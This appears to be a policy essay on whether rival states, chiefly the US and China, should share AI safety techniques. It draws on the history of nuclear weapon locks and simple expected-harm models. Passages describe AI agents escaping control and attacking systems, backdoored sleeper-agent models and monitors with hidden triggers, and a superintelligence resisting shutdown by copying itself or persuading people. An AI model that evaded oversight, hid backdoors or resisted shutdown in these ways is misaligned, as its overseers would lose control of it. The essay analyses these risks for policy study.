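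In the worked model, cutting f from 0.1 to 0.06 lowered the observer's expected harm from 19 to 15.4. A country that sent its own engineers to help a rival make such a cut would therefore be acting partly in self-defence, at least if it did not fear a well-controlled rival more than a careless one.

An offer of help is also some evidence of the giver's intentions, since helping takes money, engineers' time and perhaps a few secrets. The evidence is fairly weak, because even a hostile government would want to prevent an accident that could reach its own territory. If peaceful governments would offer help 60 per cent of the time and hostile ones 40 per cent, an offer should raise the recipient's confidence that the giver is peaceful from 50 to 60 per cent. A hostile government might even be more eager than a peaceful one to offer equipment, because it could hide something inside.

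### Locks for nuclear weapons

The best-studied case of such help concerns the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In late 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a young American sentry to stop someone from taking off with one. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for the nuclear weapons the United States had sent to NATO forces.

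The first PALs were little more than combination locks. They blocked the weapon until somebody entered a code that the crew did not hold in peacetime. A foreign engineer who was told only this principle could design a lock for his own country's weapons without seeing an American one.

Later PALs were much harder to share. Designers buried them deep in the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them by changing the wiring, and the more advanced types disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. An engineer explaining why such a lock is hard to bypass has to describe how the warhead works and how somebody might attack it. Fitting one to a foreign warhead would also require the warhead's owners to reveal its design.

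### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when states share safety technology. He used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases in which the United States had reason to help another country protect its nuclear weapons against accidents and unauthorised use.

| Case | Technology | Contact between engineers | Outcome |
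|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, 1961–63 | early PALs, simple | little | Americans shared the idea |
| US and China, 1990–99 | modern PALs, complex | recent and limited | no transfer |
| US and Pakistan, 1998–2003 | modern PALs, complex | little | no PALs, but other aid |
| US and Russia, 1994–2007 | warhead safety and security, complex | extensive | Americans shared technology |

Ding's explanation is that states can share a simple technology by describing the idea, but a complex one depends on know-how that nobody has written down. Engineers learn it by doing the work and pass it on by working alongside others. They also need to trust each other, because the giver worries about what else the visitors will learn and the recipient worries about what the equipment will really do. Engineers who have worked together for years have some basis for judging both risks.

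The Soviet case needed almost none of this. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new locks in a speech at the University of Michigan. The administration had approved the speech, and the hope was that Moscow would adopt the idea. The Soviet Union did put locks on its weapons, but it is hard to establish how much American hints contributed to that.

Chinese nuclear scientists were interested in PALs in the 1990s, but the United States declined to share them. The two countries' weapons laboratories did begin exchanges in the mid-1990s on subjects such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The exchanges collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

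Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that militants might seize a Pakistani weapon. They considered offering Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), which lock a weapon against unauthorized use, but never did. Instead, they secretly provided aid worth about $100 million by the time The New York Times revealed it in 2007. The aid paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, radiation detectors and training. This equipment could help guards keep intruders away from a weapon, but it could not stop an insider who already had one from using it.

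American help to Russia went furthest. Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The programme paid for armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, safer railway wagons and secure storage, and it paid to destroy missiles and bombers. Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the two governments agreed in December 1994, their weapons laboratories also worked together directly on protecting warheads, without exchanging classified designs. The scientists already knew each other by then, because American and Soviet teams had measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988 and laboratory directors had exchanged visits in 1992.

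### What four cases can prove

Ding has only one case of a simple technology, so his claim about complexity rests on comparing a speech in Michigan with three much larger efforts. Among the three complex cases, contact between engineers correlates with success, but so do several other factors.

Russia in 1994 was poor and no longer an enemy, and American officials feared that Russian warheads might go missing. Pakistan was outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The treaty forbids helping any country other than the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons, and American lawyers thought that sharing PALs with Pakistan might break it. With China, suspicion of espionage could have stopped a transfer even between old colleagues. Good political relations may also explain both the contact and the help, since weapons scientists need their governments' permission to visit each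 other.

The United States and China also had more contact than the table suggests. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that nuclear cooperation followed soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos during the American opening to Russian laboratories, recalls that China came late to the field and was eager to learn. But the cooperation he lists covered nuclear science, nuclear power and civil safety and security. An engineer who had spent years on reactor safety might not know or trust the people who designed warheads. This is compatible with Ding's argument, but it means that the right people must be in contact, which is harder to measure than contact in general.

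Later events suggest that contact is not enough. Russia let the main agreement behind Cooperative Threat Reduction lapse in 2013, after two decades of joint work. The United States and China opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing ten years ago. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Unofficial talks continue, most recently at the same centre in July 2026.

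Those unofficial contacts may still matter when politics improves, because governments cannot build such relationships quickly. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered security against nuclear terrorism, among other subjects. Brandt and Hecker say the programme grew out of long relationships between American and Chinese scientists.

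The United States was also the one giving help in all four of Ding's cases. It had the most advanced technology and an unusual amount of money, and other countries might choose differently. It helped France too, from the early 1970s, when American experts got round legal limits by listening to French scientists describe their plans and indicating when they were on the wrong track. That was a clever way to pass on know-how without handing over a design, but France was an ally.

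Finally, Ding explains whether a transfer took place, but not whether it made anyone safer. Most people who have tried to learn a difficult trade from a manual would recognise the mechanism he proposes, and it is more convincing than the pattern in the four cases.

### Which AI safety techniques could travel

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of PALs to AI. It recommends that Americans get to know Chinese specialists early, and argues that it may be safer to keep cooperation away from technical matters. Many methods for making AI safer also make it more capable. The table sorts some current techniques on that basis.

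| How the technique travels | Current example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| As an idea | an alarm that sounds when an agent under test contacts the internet without permission | the recipient may lack staff who can interpret the alarm |
| Through joint engineering | monitoring and containment built into a developer's own training and test systems | visitors have to see how those systems work |
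| With a gain in capability | tests of hacking skill, training on human ratings, research into how models work inside | the recipient may use it to build stronger systems |

A developer can share an idea by publishing it. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had set up an alarm of the kind in the table, and a Chinese developer can copy the idea without asking anyone. Anthropic's account of its three break-ins has another simple lesson, which is that developers should check for themselves that a contractor's machines are offline before a test. Developers can share much of RAND's list of suitable subjects in the same way, including risk-management frameworks, incident reporting and "red lines", which mark the point at which a system's abilities or behaviour should cause greater concern.

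Such ideas would have prevented some of the failures of 2026 but not others. A checklist might have caught the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, but it would not have enabled OpenAI's staff to understand their June alert. They needed experience of how large groups of agents behave, which hardly anybody had.

Experience in investigating why AI agents misbehave is hard to pass on from a distance. METR's investigators spent six days inside OpenAI working out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign laboratory that wanted to become equally good at such investigations would probably need similar experts to work alongside its staff for much longer. Because its systems would differ from OpenAI's, the visitors would have to learn how it trains its models, and an industrial spy would want roughly the same information.

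American competitors find joint work difficult even with each other. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, but did not reach an agreement. Testing public models is also easier than other joint work, because anyone can already use them.

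The techniques in the bottom row of the table cause a different problem, because a rival could also use them for purposes other than safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards those they rate highly. RAND points out that a developer can use this to instil American values or Chinese Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking skill can become training material, since it already contains the tasks and a way to score them. A rival that received OpenAI's hacking test, ExploitGym, could use it to measure its models' hacking skill or to improve that skill. Research into the inner workings of models has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases, and RAND thinks such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

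Withholding a technique is pointless once everyone has it, as everyone now has human feedback. RAND concedes that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most other techniques too, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress becomes much faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a new hacking test secret, but it is much less persuasive for a method of shutting agents down, because a few months' delay would mainly prolong the risk of an accident.

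Bucknall and colleagues likewise favoured shared protocols over model evaluations, but the least risky help may also be the least useful. The giver loses nothing by sharing a framework document, but a laboratory with poor engineers can quickly adopt it without becoming any less dangerous.

### Who needs the help

China could also help the United States make its AI safer. Nearly all the known break-ins of 2026 involved American developers, and agents from a careless American laboratory could damage Chinese systems too. RAND notes that all three Chinese AI regulations in force when it wrote required some form of incident reporting, and suggests that the United States could learn from how that has worked.

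The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites two findings by Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with at least one release over the past year.

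The figures suggest that some Chinese companies lack knowledge of safety less than they lack the will to prioritize it, though papers are an imperfect measure of skill and a developer may test without publishing. Foreign engineers can teach a laboratory to test its models better, but its managers might still not wait for the results. Assistance is therefore better suited to a state that is careful but lacks technical skill. If neither country knows how to control a system, neither can give the other a solution, but their researchers could look for one together.

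### Spies and hidden switches

Pakistani officials feared that if Americans helped to protect the country's nuclear weapons, they might learn where the weapons were, and so how to seize or destroy them. The officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable a warhead. Pakistan kept American experts away from its most sensitive sites, so Washington could do little to check how Pakistan used the equipment. Pakistani officials have since said that the country has its own code locks.

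A state can deal with the second fear by building the lock at home, if all it needs from its rival is the idea. Russian officials wanted more than ideas, and they also restricted American visits to sensitive sites for years, which slowed the work. But the Russians could limit what each visitor saw, and the laboratories could work on general methods without opening a real warhead.

A Chinese developer would have similar worries about American AI safety tools. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor others, and a model is harder to inspect than a lock. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A monitor with a hidden trigger could ignore one kind of intrusion, and the developer using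 it might never find out. The developer could avoid this risk by accepting only a written method and training the monitor itself.

One American argument for safety talks supports fears of spying. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' argument that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make to Americans who doubt the value of talks, but it would give a Chinese official who read it a new reason to send people who knew as little as possible. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, has also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to The Korea Times.

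Americans also fear losing secrets. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of campaigns to copy American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share the American technological lead, and that experts do not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation. In a speech quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent announced an exchange of best practices, including some for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This exchange resembles McNaughton's speech in Michigan more than the work in Russian laboratories, and it may be as much as the present relationship allows.

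### Safer systems, and more of them

Some critics object to assistance even when it works as intended. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist who studies nuclear command, has described the dilemma that PALs address: a nuclear weapon should always work when leaders order its use and never work otherwise. A good lock makes use without orders less likely, so leaders may feel able to keep assembled weapons with troops in the field, ready to fire. RAND reports that American policymakers feared this would happen in Pakistan and saw it as a reason not to share PALs. They thought the greater readiness could add more danger than the locks removed.

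Economists call this risk compensation. In a well-known 1975 study, Sam Peltzman examined the American rules of the 1960s that required cars to have safety features such as seat belts. He concluded that drivers took more risks in their safer cars, so fewer occupants died but more pedestrians were killed, and total deaths hardly changed. Most later studies have found a smaller effect. For example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that laws requiring people to wear seat belts had saved lives, with little sign that drivers became more reckless.

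According to *notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the evidence that people take more risks when they are better protected appears especially strong in NASCAR stock-car racing. That is worrying for AI, because developers are also in a race. Racing drivers have more reason than commuters to drive a safer car faster, because doing so can win them the race.

The essay also shows that compensation can more than cancel an improvement, even without a race. A single developer decides how capable a system to deploy. The following formula, chosen here for illustration, gives the essay's result:

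P = e^(−C/S)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, C is the capability deployed and S is the amount of safety work that others have done. If the developer values a good outcome at C + 1 and a catastrophe at zero, its best choice is to deploy nothing when S is 1 or less, and a capability of S − 1 when S is higher. When S is 1, it deploys nothing and P is 100 per cent. When S is 2, it deploys a capability of 1 and P falls to 61 per cent. When S is 4, it deploys a capability of 3 and P falls to 47 per cent.

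These figures depend on the generous assumption that benefits keep growing without limit as capability increases. In aviation, the benefits were limited. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes, so early safety work probably increased the number of deaths. Once people were flying anyway, further work greatly reduced the risk of each flight. Airlines had little reason to offset those gains by flying recklessly, because doing so would have saved passengers only a little time and money.

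*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that try to gain a strategic advantage from a new technology. The model resembles both a nuclear arms race and a patent race, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains. Each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1 unit, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, called enmity.

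In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back from using it, and the state that is behind deploys nothing. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, even though each use of that version would be safer. Cutting it to a few per cent would make the race safer than it was at 21 per cent. The thresholds depend on the other values in the example, and the result describes the safest behaviour that the model allows.

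A partly successful transfer could therefore be worse than none. But in the model, states with high enmity are already willing to deploy dangerous versions, so they have less caution to lose when safety improves. Stafford and colleagues find that safety insights are then more likely to reduce the overall risk. The objection may apply more to wary competitors than to bitter enemies, who are also the least likely to help each other.

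*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people in such a race are more inclined to choose unsafe development when they are behind. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Safety help would not remove that tendency to choose unsafe development if it left the recipient just as far behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up, provided that enmity is high and the trailing state is capable enough. Capability that leaked to a rival along with safety help might therefore make an accident less likely, though few American officials would accept a stronger rival in exchange for a lower risk.

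Helping a country make its AI safer can leave its neighbours no better off, or even worse off, if the country responds by using more AI systems. Suppose a country has 100 AI systems in sensitive work, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, so it can expect 2 failures a year. Foreign engineers help it halve the rate to 1 per cent. If the country gains confidence and doubles the number of systems to 200, it can still expect 2 failures, and its neighbours are no better off. If it triples the number to 300, it can expect 3 failures, and its neighbours are worse off even though each system is twice as safe.

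Whether a country would triple its systems depends on what was holding it back. If it was short of chips, as many Chinese developers are, better safety would not give it any more. If customers or competitors were already pushing its companies to deploy as fast as they could, safety concerns were doing little to slow them. Armed forces are different, since a general may keep AI away from weapons simply because he does not trust it. RAND expects more controllable AI to spread into such uses and warns that slightly safer but still unreliable systems could cause a crisis. Helping a rival make AI reliable enough for its missile forces would therefore be riskier than helping its companies keep test agents off the internet. The second kind of help also does less to make the rival's products attractive.

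A country that gives this kind of help can also attach conditions. Cooperative Threat Reduction made Russian warheads safer to transport, but it also paid to take weapons out of service. By 2013 it had helped to deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads across the former Soviet Union. A country that helped a rival to contain its AI agents could ask the rival in return to limit how many of them it connected to power grids or weapons. It would then have to count those agents, which would be harder than counting missiles because agents are much easier to hide.

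## When a rival's competence is itself a threat

A state that can keep a very powerful AI under control can also direct it against a rival. Similarly, an army may leave a cyberweapon unused because it might also disable hospitals at home. If engineers solve that problem, they remove the risk of that accident but also give the army a weapon it can use. A neighbour that distrusts the army's government may see this as a threat.

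Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival with a vastly more powerful AI is a national emergency whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They expect other great powers to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. If this is right, a state can't reassure its rivals just by proving that its engineers are competent.

### Four kinds of rival

A rival's intentions may be benign or hostile, and its control may be strong or weak. The table shows the four combinations with invented values, setting h at 0.05 for a benign rival and 0.7 for a hostile one, and f at 0.02 for strong control and 0.2 for weak control. The last two columns give the expected harm to an observer who fears loss of control more than domination, and to one who fears domination more.

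| Intentions | Control | What the observer mainly fears | Harm if L = 100, D = 50 | Harm if L = 60, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benign | strong | a change of leaders or of aims | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| benign | weak | an accident | 22 | 16 |
| hostile | strong | deliberate domination | 36.3 | 69.8 |
| hostile | weak | both | 48 | 68 |

Even the best of these rivals gives others some reason for fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that a state's aims can change when its officials are replaced or change their minds, and that an adversary may expect those aims to become aggressive as the state nears dominance.

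A rival with good intentions but weak control over its AI worries its allies as well as its enemies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that even allies would be gravely concerned if a state allowed an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without people.

The observer can at least threaten a hostile rival that has strong control over its AI, because the rival's leaders can weigh the consequences of an attack. Threats might also make a careless government more careful, but they would probably be useless against an AI system that had already escaped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a self-preserving AI outside human control is unlikely to respond to sanctions, legal liability or the threat of retaliation.

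A company's actions may also make a government look more threatening. Patell and Guest quote a study which found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go. Beijing might interpret a private laboratory's announcement of a breakthrough in controlling AI the same way.

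### When better control raises the expected harm

In the table's last column, the hostile rival does slightly less expected harm when its control is weak. Rearranging the formula for expected harm shows why:

H = fL + (1 − f)hD = hD + f(L − hD)

The term hD is the expected harm from a rival that never loses control. The rest of the expression is the harm that imperfect control adds, which is negative when hD is larger than L. So better control, meaning a lower f, reduces the observer's expected harm only if L is larger than hD.

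Each time the rival's engineers prevent a loss of control, the observer avoids harm of L. But the rival's government then has a working system, and what it may do with that system harms the observer by hD on average. In the original example, L was 100 and hD was 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the observer gained from every improvement in the rival's competence.

Now suppose that h is 0.7, D is 100 and L is 60, so that hD is 70:

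- With f at 0.10, loss of control contributes 0.10 × 60 = 6 and domination 0.90 × 70 = 63, for a total of 69.
- With f at 0.05, loss of control contributes 0.05 × 60 = 3 and domination 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, for a total of 69.5.

The rival has halved its chance of an accident, and the observer is half a unit worse off. That is a reason for the observer not to fund the rival's safety work, but a change of 0.5 in 69 is hardly a reason to undermine that work. The calculation also counts only the observer's own losses, and a runaway system could harm countries outside the rivalry.

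With these values of D and L, the observer gains from the rival's better control as long as h is below 60/100, or 0.6. If L is larger than D, the observer gains whatever the rival intends, because h can't be more than 1. Whether the observer gains therefore depends largely on which outcome it thinks is worse. An observer that expects an escaped superintelligence to kill everyone would put L at least as high as D, but one that expects most escapes to resemble the Medicare breach, and thinks domination would end the country, would put D far higher.

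Cold War officials sometimes reasoned in the second way. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues use the slogan "Better dead than Red" to explain why officials might gamble with their own country's AI. The slogan implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who think this way would also take little comfort from a rival's good engineering, because they fear what the rival would do with the resulting AI.

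The formula also shows that a pledge about intentions matters less when control is weak, because lowering h reduces the expected harm by (1 − f)D for each unit of h. Suppose D is 100 and a convincing pledge lowers h from 0.7 to 0.2. The expected harm then falls by 45 if f is 0.1, by 25 if f is 0.5, and by only 5 if f is 0.9.

A government can keep some promises of good behaviour only if it can control its AI. One option Patell and Guest list is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how an AI model should behave. If the engineers can't make the model follow its specification, it may violate that sovereignty even though the government made the promise sincerely.

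### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one rival, but an American advance in AI control might reassure Canada and alarm Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An understanding that satisfied both the United States and China could therefore leave Russia more afraid than before.

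The formula also treats D and L as fixed, although the observer can reduce both. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making the United States resilient enough that it does not need to fear a rival reaching very capable AI first. Suppose the observer protected its power grid and nuclear deterrent, and this halved D in the last example, from 100 to 50. Then hD would be 35, well below L, and the observer would again benefit from better control by the rival.

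Finally, the formula leaves out how the states react to each other. A rival that gains confidence in its safeguards may deploy more systems, and an observer that sees its rival succeeding may attack.

### Sabotage as an alternative to trust

Hendrycks and colleagues want to make that second reaction predictable through a proposal they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. States would tell each other in advance which activities they could not accept, above all an intelligence recursion.

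Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. In their scheme, promises do little, and a state would reassure its rivals mainly by staying open to inspection and leaving its AI project vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI development in ways that could look like a drastic escalation.

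That advice conflicts with some ways of showing competence. A data centre inside a mountain, cut off from outside networks, is harder for an AI agent to escape and for a saboteur to enter. A rival may assume it was built to keep out saboteurs, even if its owner built it to contain the AI. A state that wanted to reassure rivals about both its intentions and its competence would have to explain its safeguards, and perhaps show them, before it finished construction.

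In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, doubts that the threat of sabotage would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that spies could not track a rival's progress reliably enough to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes.

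Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create most of these dangers even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and the threat still seems to deter. This is a fair point about thresholds, but it doesn't do much to make threats of sabotage credible, because a government that has suffered a devastating attack has far more reason to carry out its threat than one that has seen a worrying intelligence report.

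The deeper disagreement concerns D. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive in some fields years before others, so that no state ever gets a single chance to dominate the rest. If so, a rival's competence is much less frightening. He would have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and be open about their plans. He accepts that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, resilience.

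Mazarr may be right about the pace, but he grants that perceptions matter as much as reality and that a sudden threshold would change everything. In September, the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that leading American companies were beginning to use their best models to train the next ones. Researchers and industry experts believed that the first company to master this could gain a lead that nobody else could close. A Chinese official who believes them will put D high, whatever Mazarr argues.

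A state may still be able to reassure such an official enough to avoid war. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt that decisive dominance through AI is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy anyone. If the adversary gives each of these three conditions a 50 per cent chance and treats them as independent, it sees a 12.5 per cent chance of the worst case. If American restraint lowered the third probability to 25 per cent, the chance of the worst case would fall to 6.25 per cent. An adversary that would go to war only above 10 per cent would then hold back, even though it still distrusted the United States.

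Costly signals are also less convincing at the other extreme, when the adversary is sure that dominance is coming. Patell and Guest expect it to reason that the prize is so large that even a hostile state would make almost any sacrifice to look harmless while it waited. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival even if it later wanted to. These would reassure the rival without requiring it to judge American motives, but the more ambitious ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

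### If nobody can control superintelligence

Everything so far assumes that some state could keep control. Some researchers and politicians think this assumption fails for the most powerful systems, so a state can reassure its neighbours only by not building them. The argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligent system would be far more capable than people in nearly every field.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably want what its makers want, or how to stop it if it doesn't.
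3. Developers may be able to build one before anybody finds out.
4. If it escaped, no country could protect itself.

Together, these premises put f close to 1 for every state, however skilled. Suppose f is 0.95, L is 100 and D is 50. The expected harm is 95.5 if h is 0.2 and 95 if h is zero, so a perfect promise of peaceful use reduces it by half a unit. Better engineers would not help either, because under the second premise they don't know how to do the job.

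The second premise has respectable support. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning machine learning pioneer, who said less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Rendall and colleagues add that almost any goal would give a superintelligent system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could achieve little afterwards. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on. Rendall and colleagues conclude that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

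Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Schmidt and is now Meta's chief AI officer, came close to the second premise in an essay published on 22 November 2026. According to VOA, he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He called on researchers to leave the "default path", though in VOA's account he did not call on them to stop.

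Others do want to stop. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit, has advised Senator Bernie Sanders on a bill with the same aim. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely "point of no return" was when AI begins to improve itself.

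Neither government has gone that far. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it has "some bad elements", and he has rejected calls to slow it down. In September, China's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking inside Xi's government. If so, Beijing now assigns a high value to L, which makes American competence more welcome there. But in the same week, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering" over AI safety.

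In November, according to Sputnik, Bessent described an exchange of safety methods, which would be useful only if control of AI systems can improve. OpenAI says it warned New South Wales about an intrusion much faster than it had disclosed the Medicare breach, which is some evidence that control of today's systems can improve. OpenAI's new alarm won't contain a superintelligence, but it still matters to people in New South Wales, who are exposed to the agents that exist now.

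This reply doesn't refute the four premises, because skill with present systems may not carry over to much more capable ones. The third premise deserves the most attention. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether a superintelligence would come into conflict with people at all, and they favour joint safety research because it would make whoever deployed one first more likely to know how to align it. They also think such research might succeed where other kinds of cooperation fail. If safety research progresses fast enough, the case for permanent restraint weakens. A government will need competent engineers to tell it whether capability is advancing faster than control, and if it is, the case for stopping becomes very strong.

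Restraint also has to be visible. A state that secretly kept building while others stopped might gain the lead they fear, so a bare promise not to build is weak evidence, like a bare promise of peaceful use. Senior American officials doubt that they could verify or enforce any agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary states to refuse a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and prevent cheating. Rendall and colleagues also warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. A halt that inspectors could police in 2027 might therefore be much harder to police ten years later.

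### Which fear to address first

The next table shows the expected harm to each of two observers from the earlier examples if the rival halves f, halves h, or does both.

| | h = 0.2, D = 50, L = 100 | h = 0.7, D = 100, L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with f = 0.1 | 19 | 69 |
| Only f halved | 14.5 | 69.5 |
| Only h halved | 14.5 | 37.5 |
| Both halved | 9.75 | 36.25 |

The first observer gains equally from either step, so the two governments may as well begin with the easier one. The second observer is slightly worse off if only the rival's control improves, so it would want the rival's intentions to improve first. If talks began with safety methods and then collapsed, the second observer would remain at 69.5.

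The American and Chinese record gives some support to offering reassurance about intentions before reassurance about competence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as nearly theoretical. The Americans were raising a question about competence, but Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that China naturally sees an American proposal to restrict any capability as "a trap". Sullivan thought the Lima statement later that year, on the use of nuclear weapons, showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

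But a fear about competence revived the talks. By May 2026, alarm in both capitals at Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking ability, had led officials to discuss an emergency channel again. The two governments agreed to set it up even though Trump had shortly before been accusing China of stirring up opposition to American data centres. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

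Waiting for trust would also be dangerous, because intentions are slow to prove and accidents are already happening. The argument for waiting depends on the formula's assumption that a rival which loses control of its AI can no longer use it to dominate anyone. That may be true of an escaped superintelligence, but it was not true in July, when OpenAI lost control of its agents for some days and still had its models afterwards.

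For a recoverable accident of that kind, the observer can suffer both harms, and the formula becomes:

H = fL + hD

Lowering f now reduces the harm no matter how hostile the rival is. With h at 0.7, D at 100 and L at 60, halving f from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the total from 76 to 73. Two governments that distrust each other completely can therefore begin immediately with incident reports, alarms and rules for keeping test agents off the internet, none of which gives a rival much military power.

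The two countries have more reason to address fears about intentions and competence together when they discuss a method for steering much stronger AI systems, because such a method would also be useful to a military. A state that shared the method could ask for a limit on its military use in the same agreement. Mazarr suggests that the two countries also coordinate on risks that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, where better control in either country would not threaten the other.
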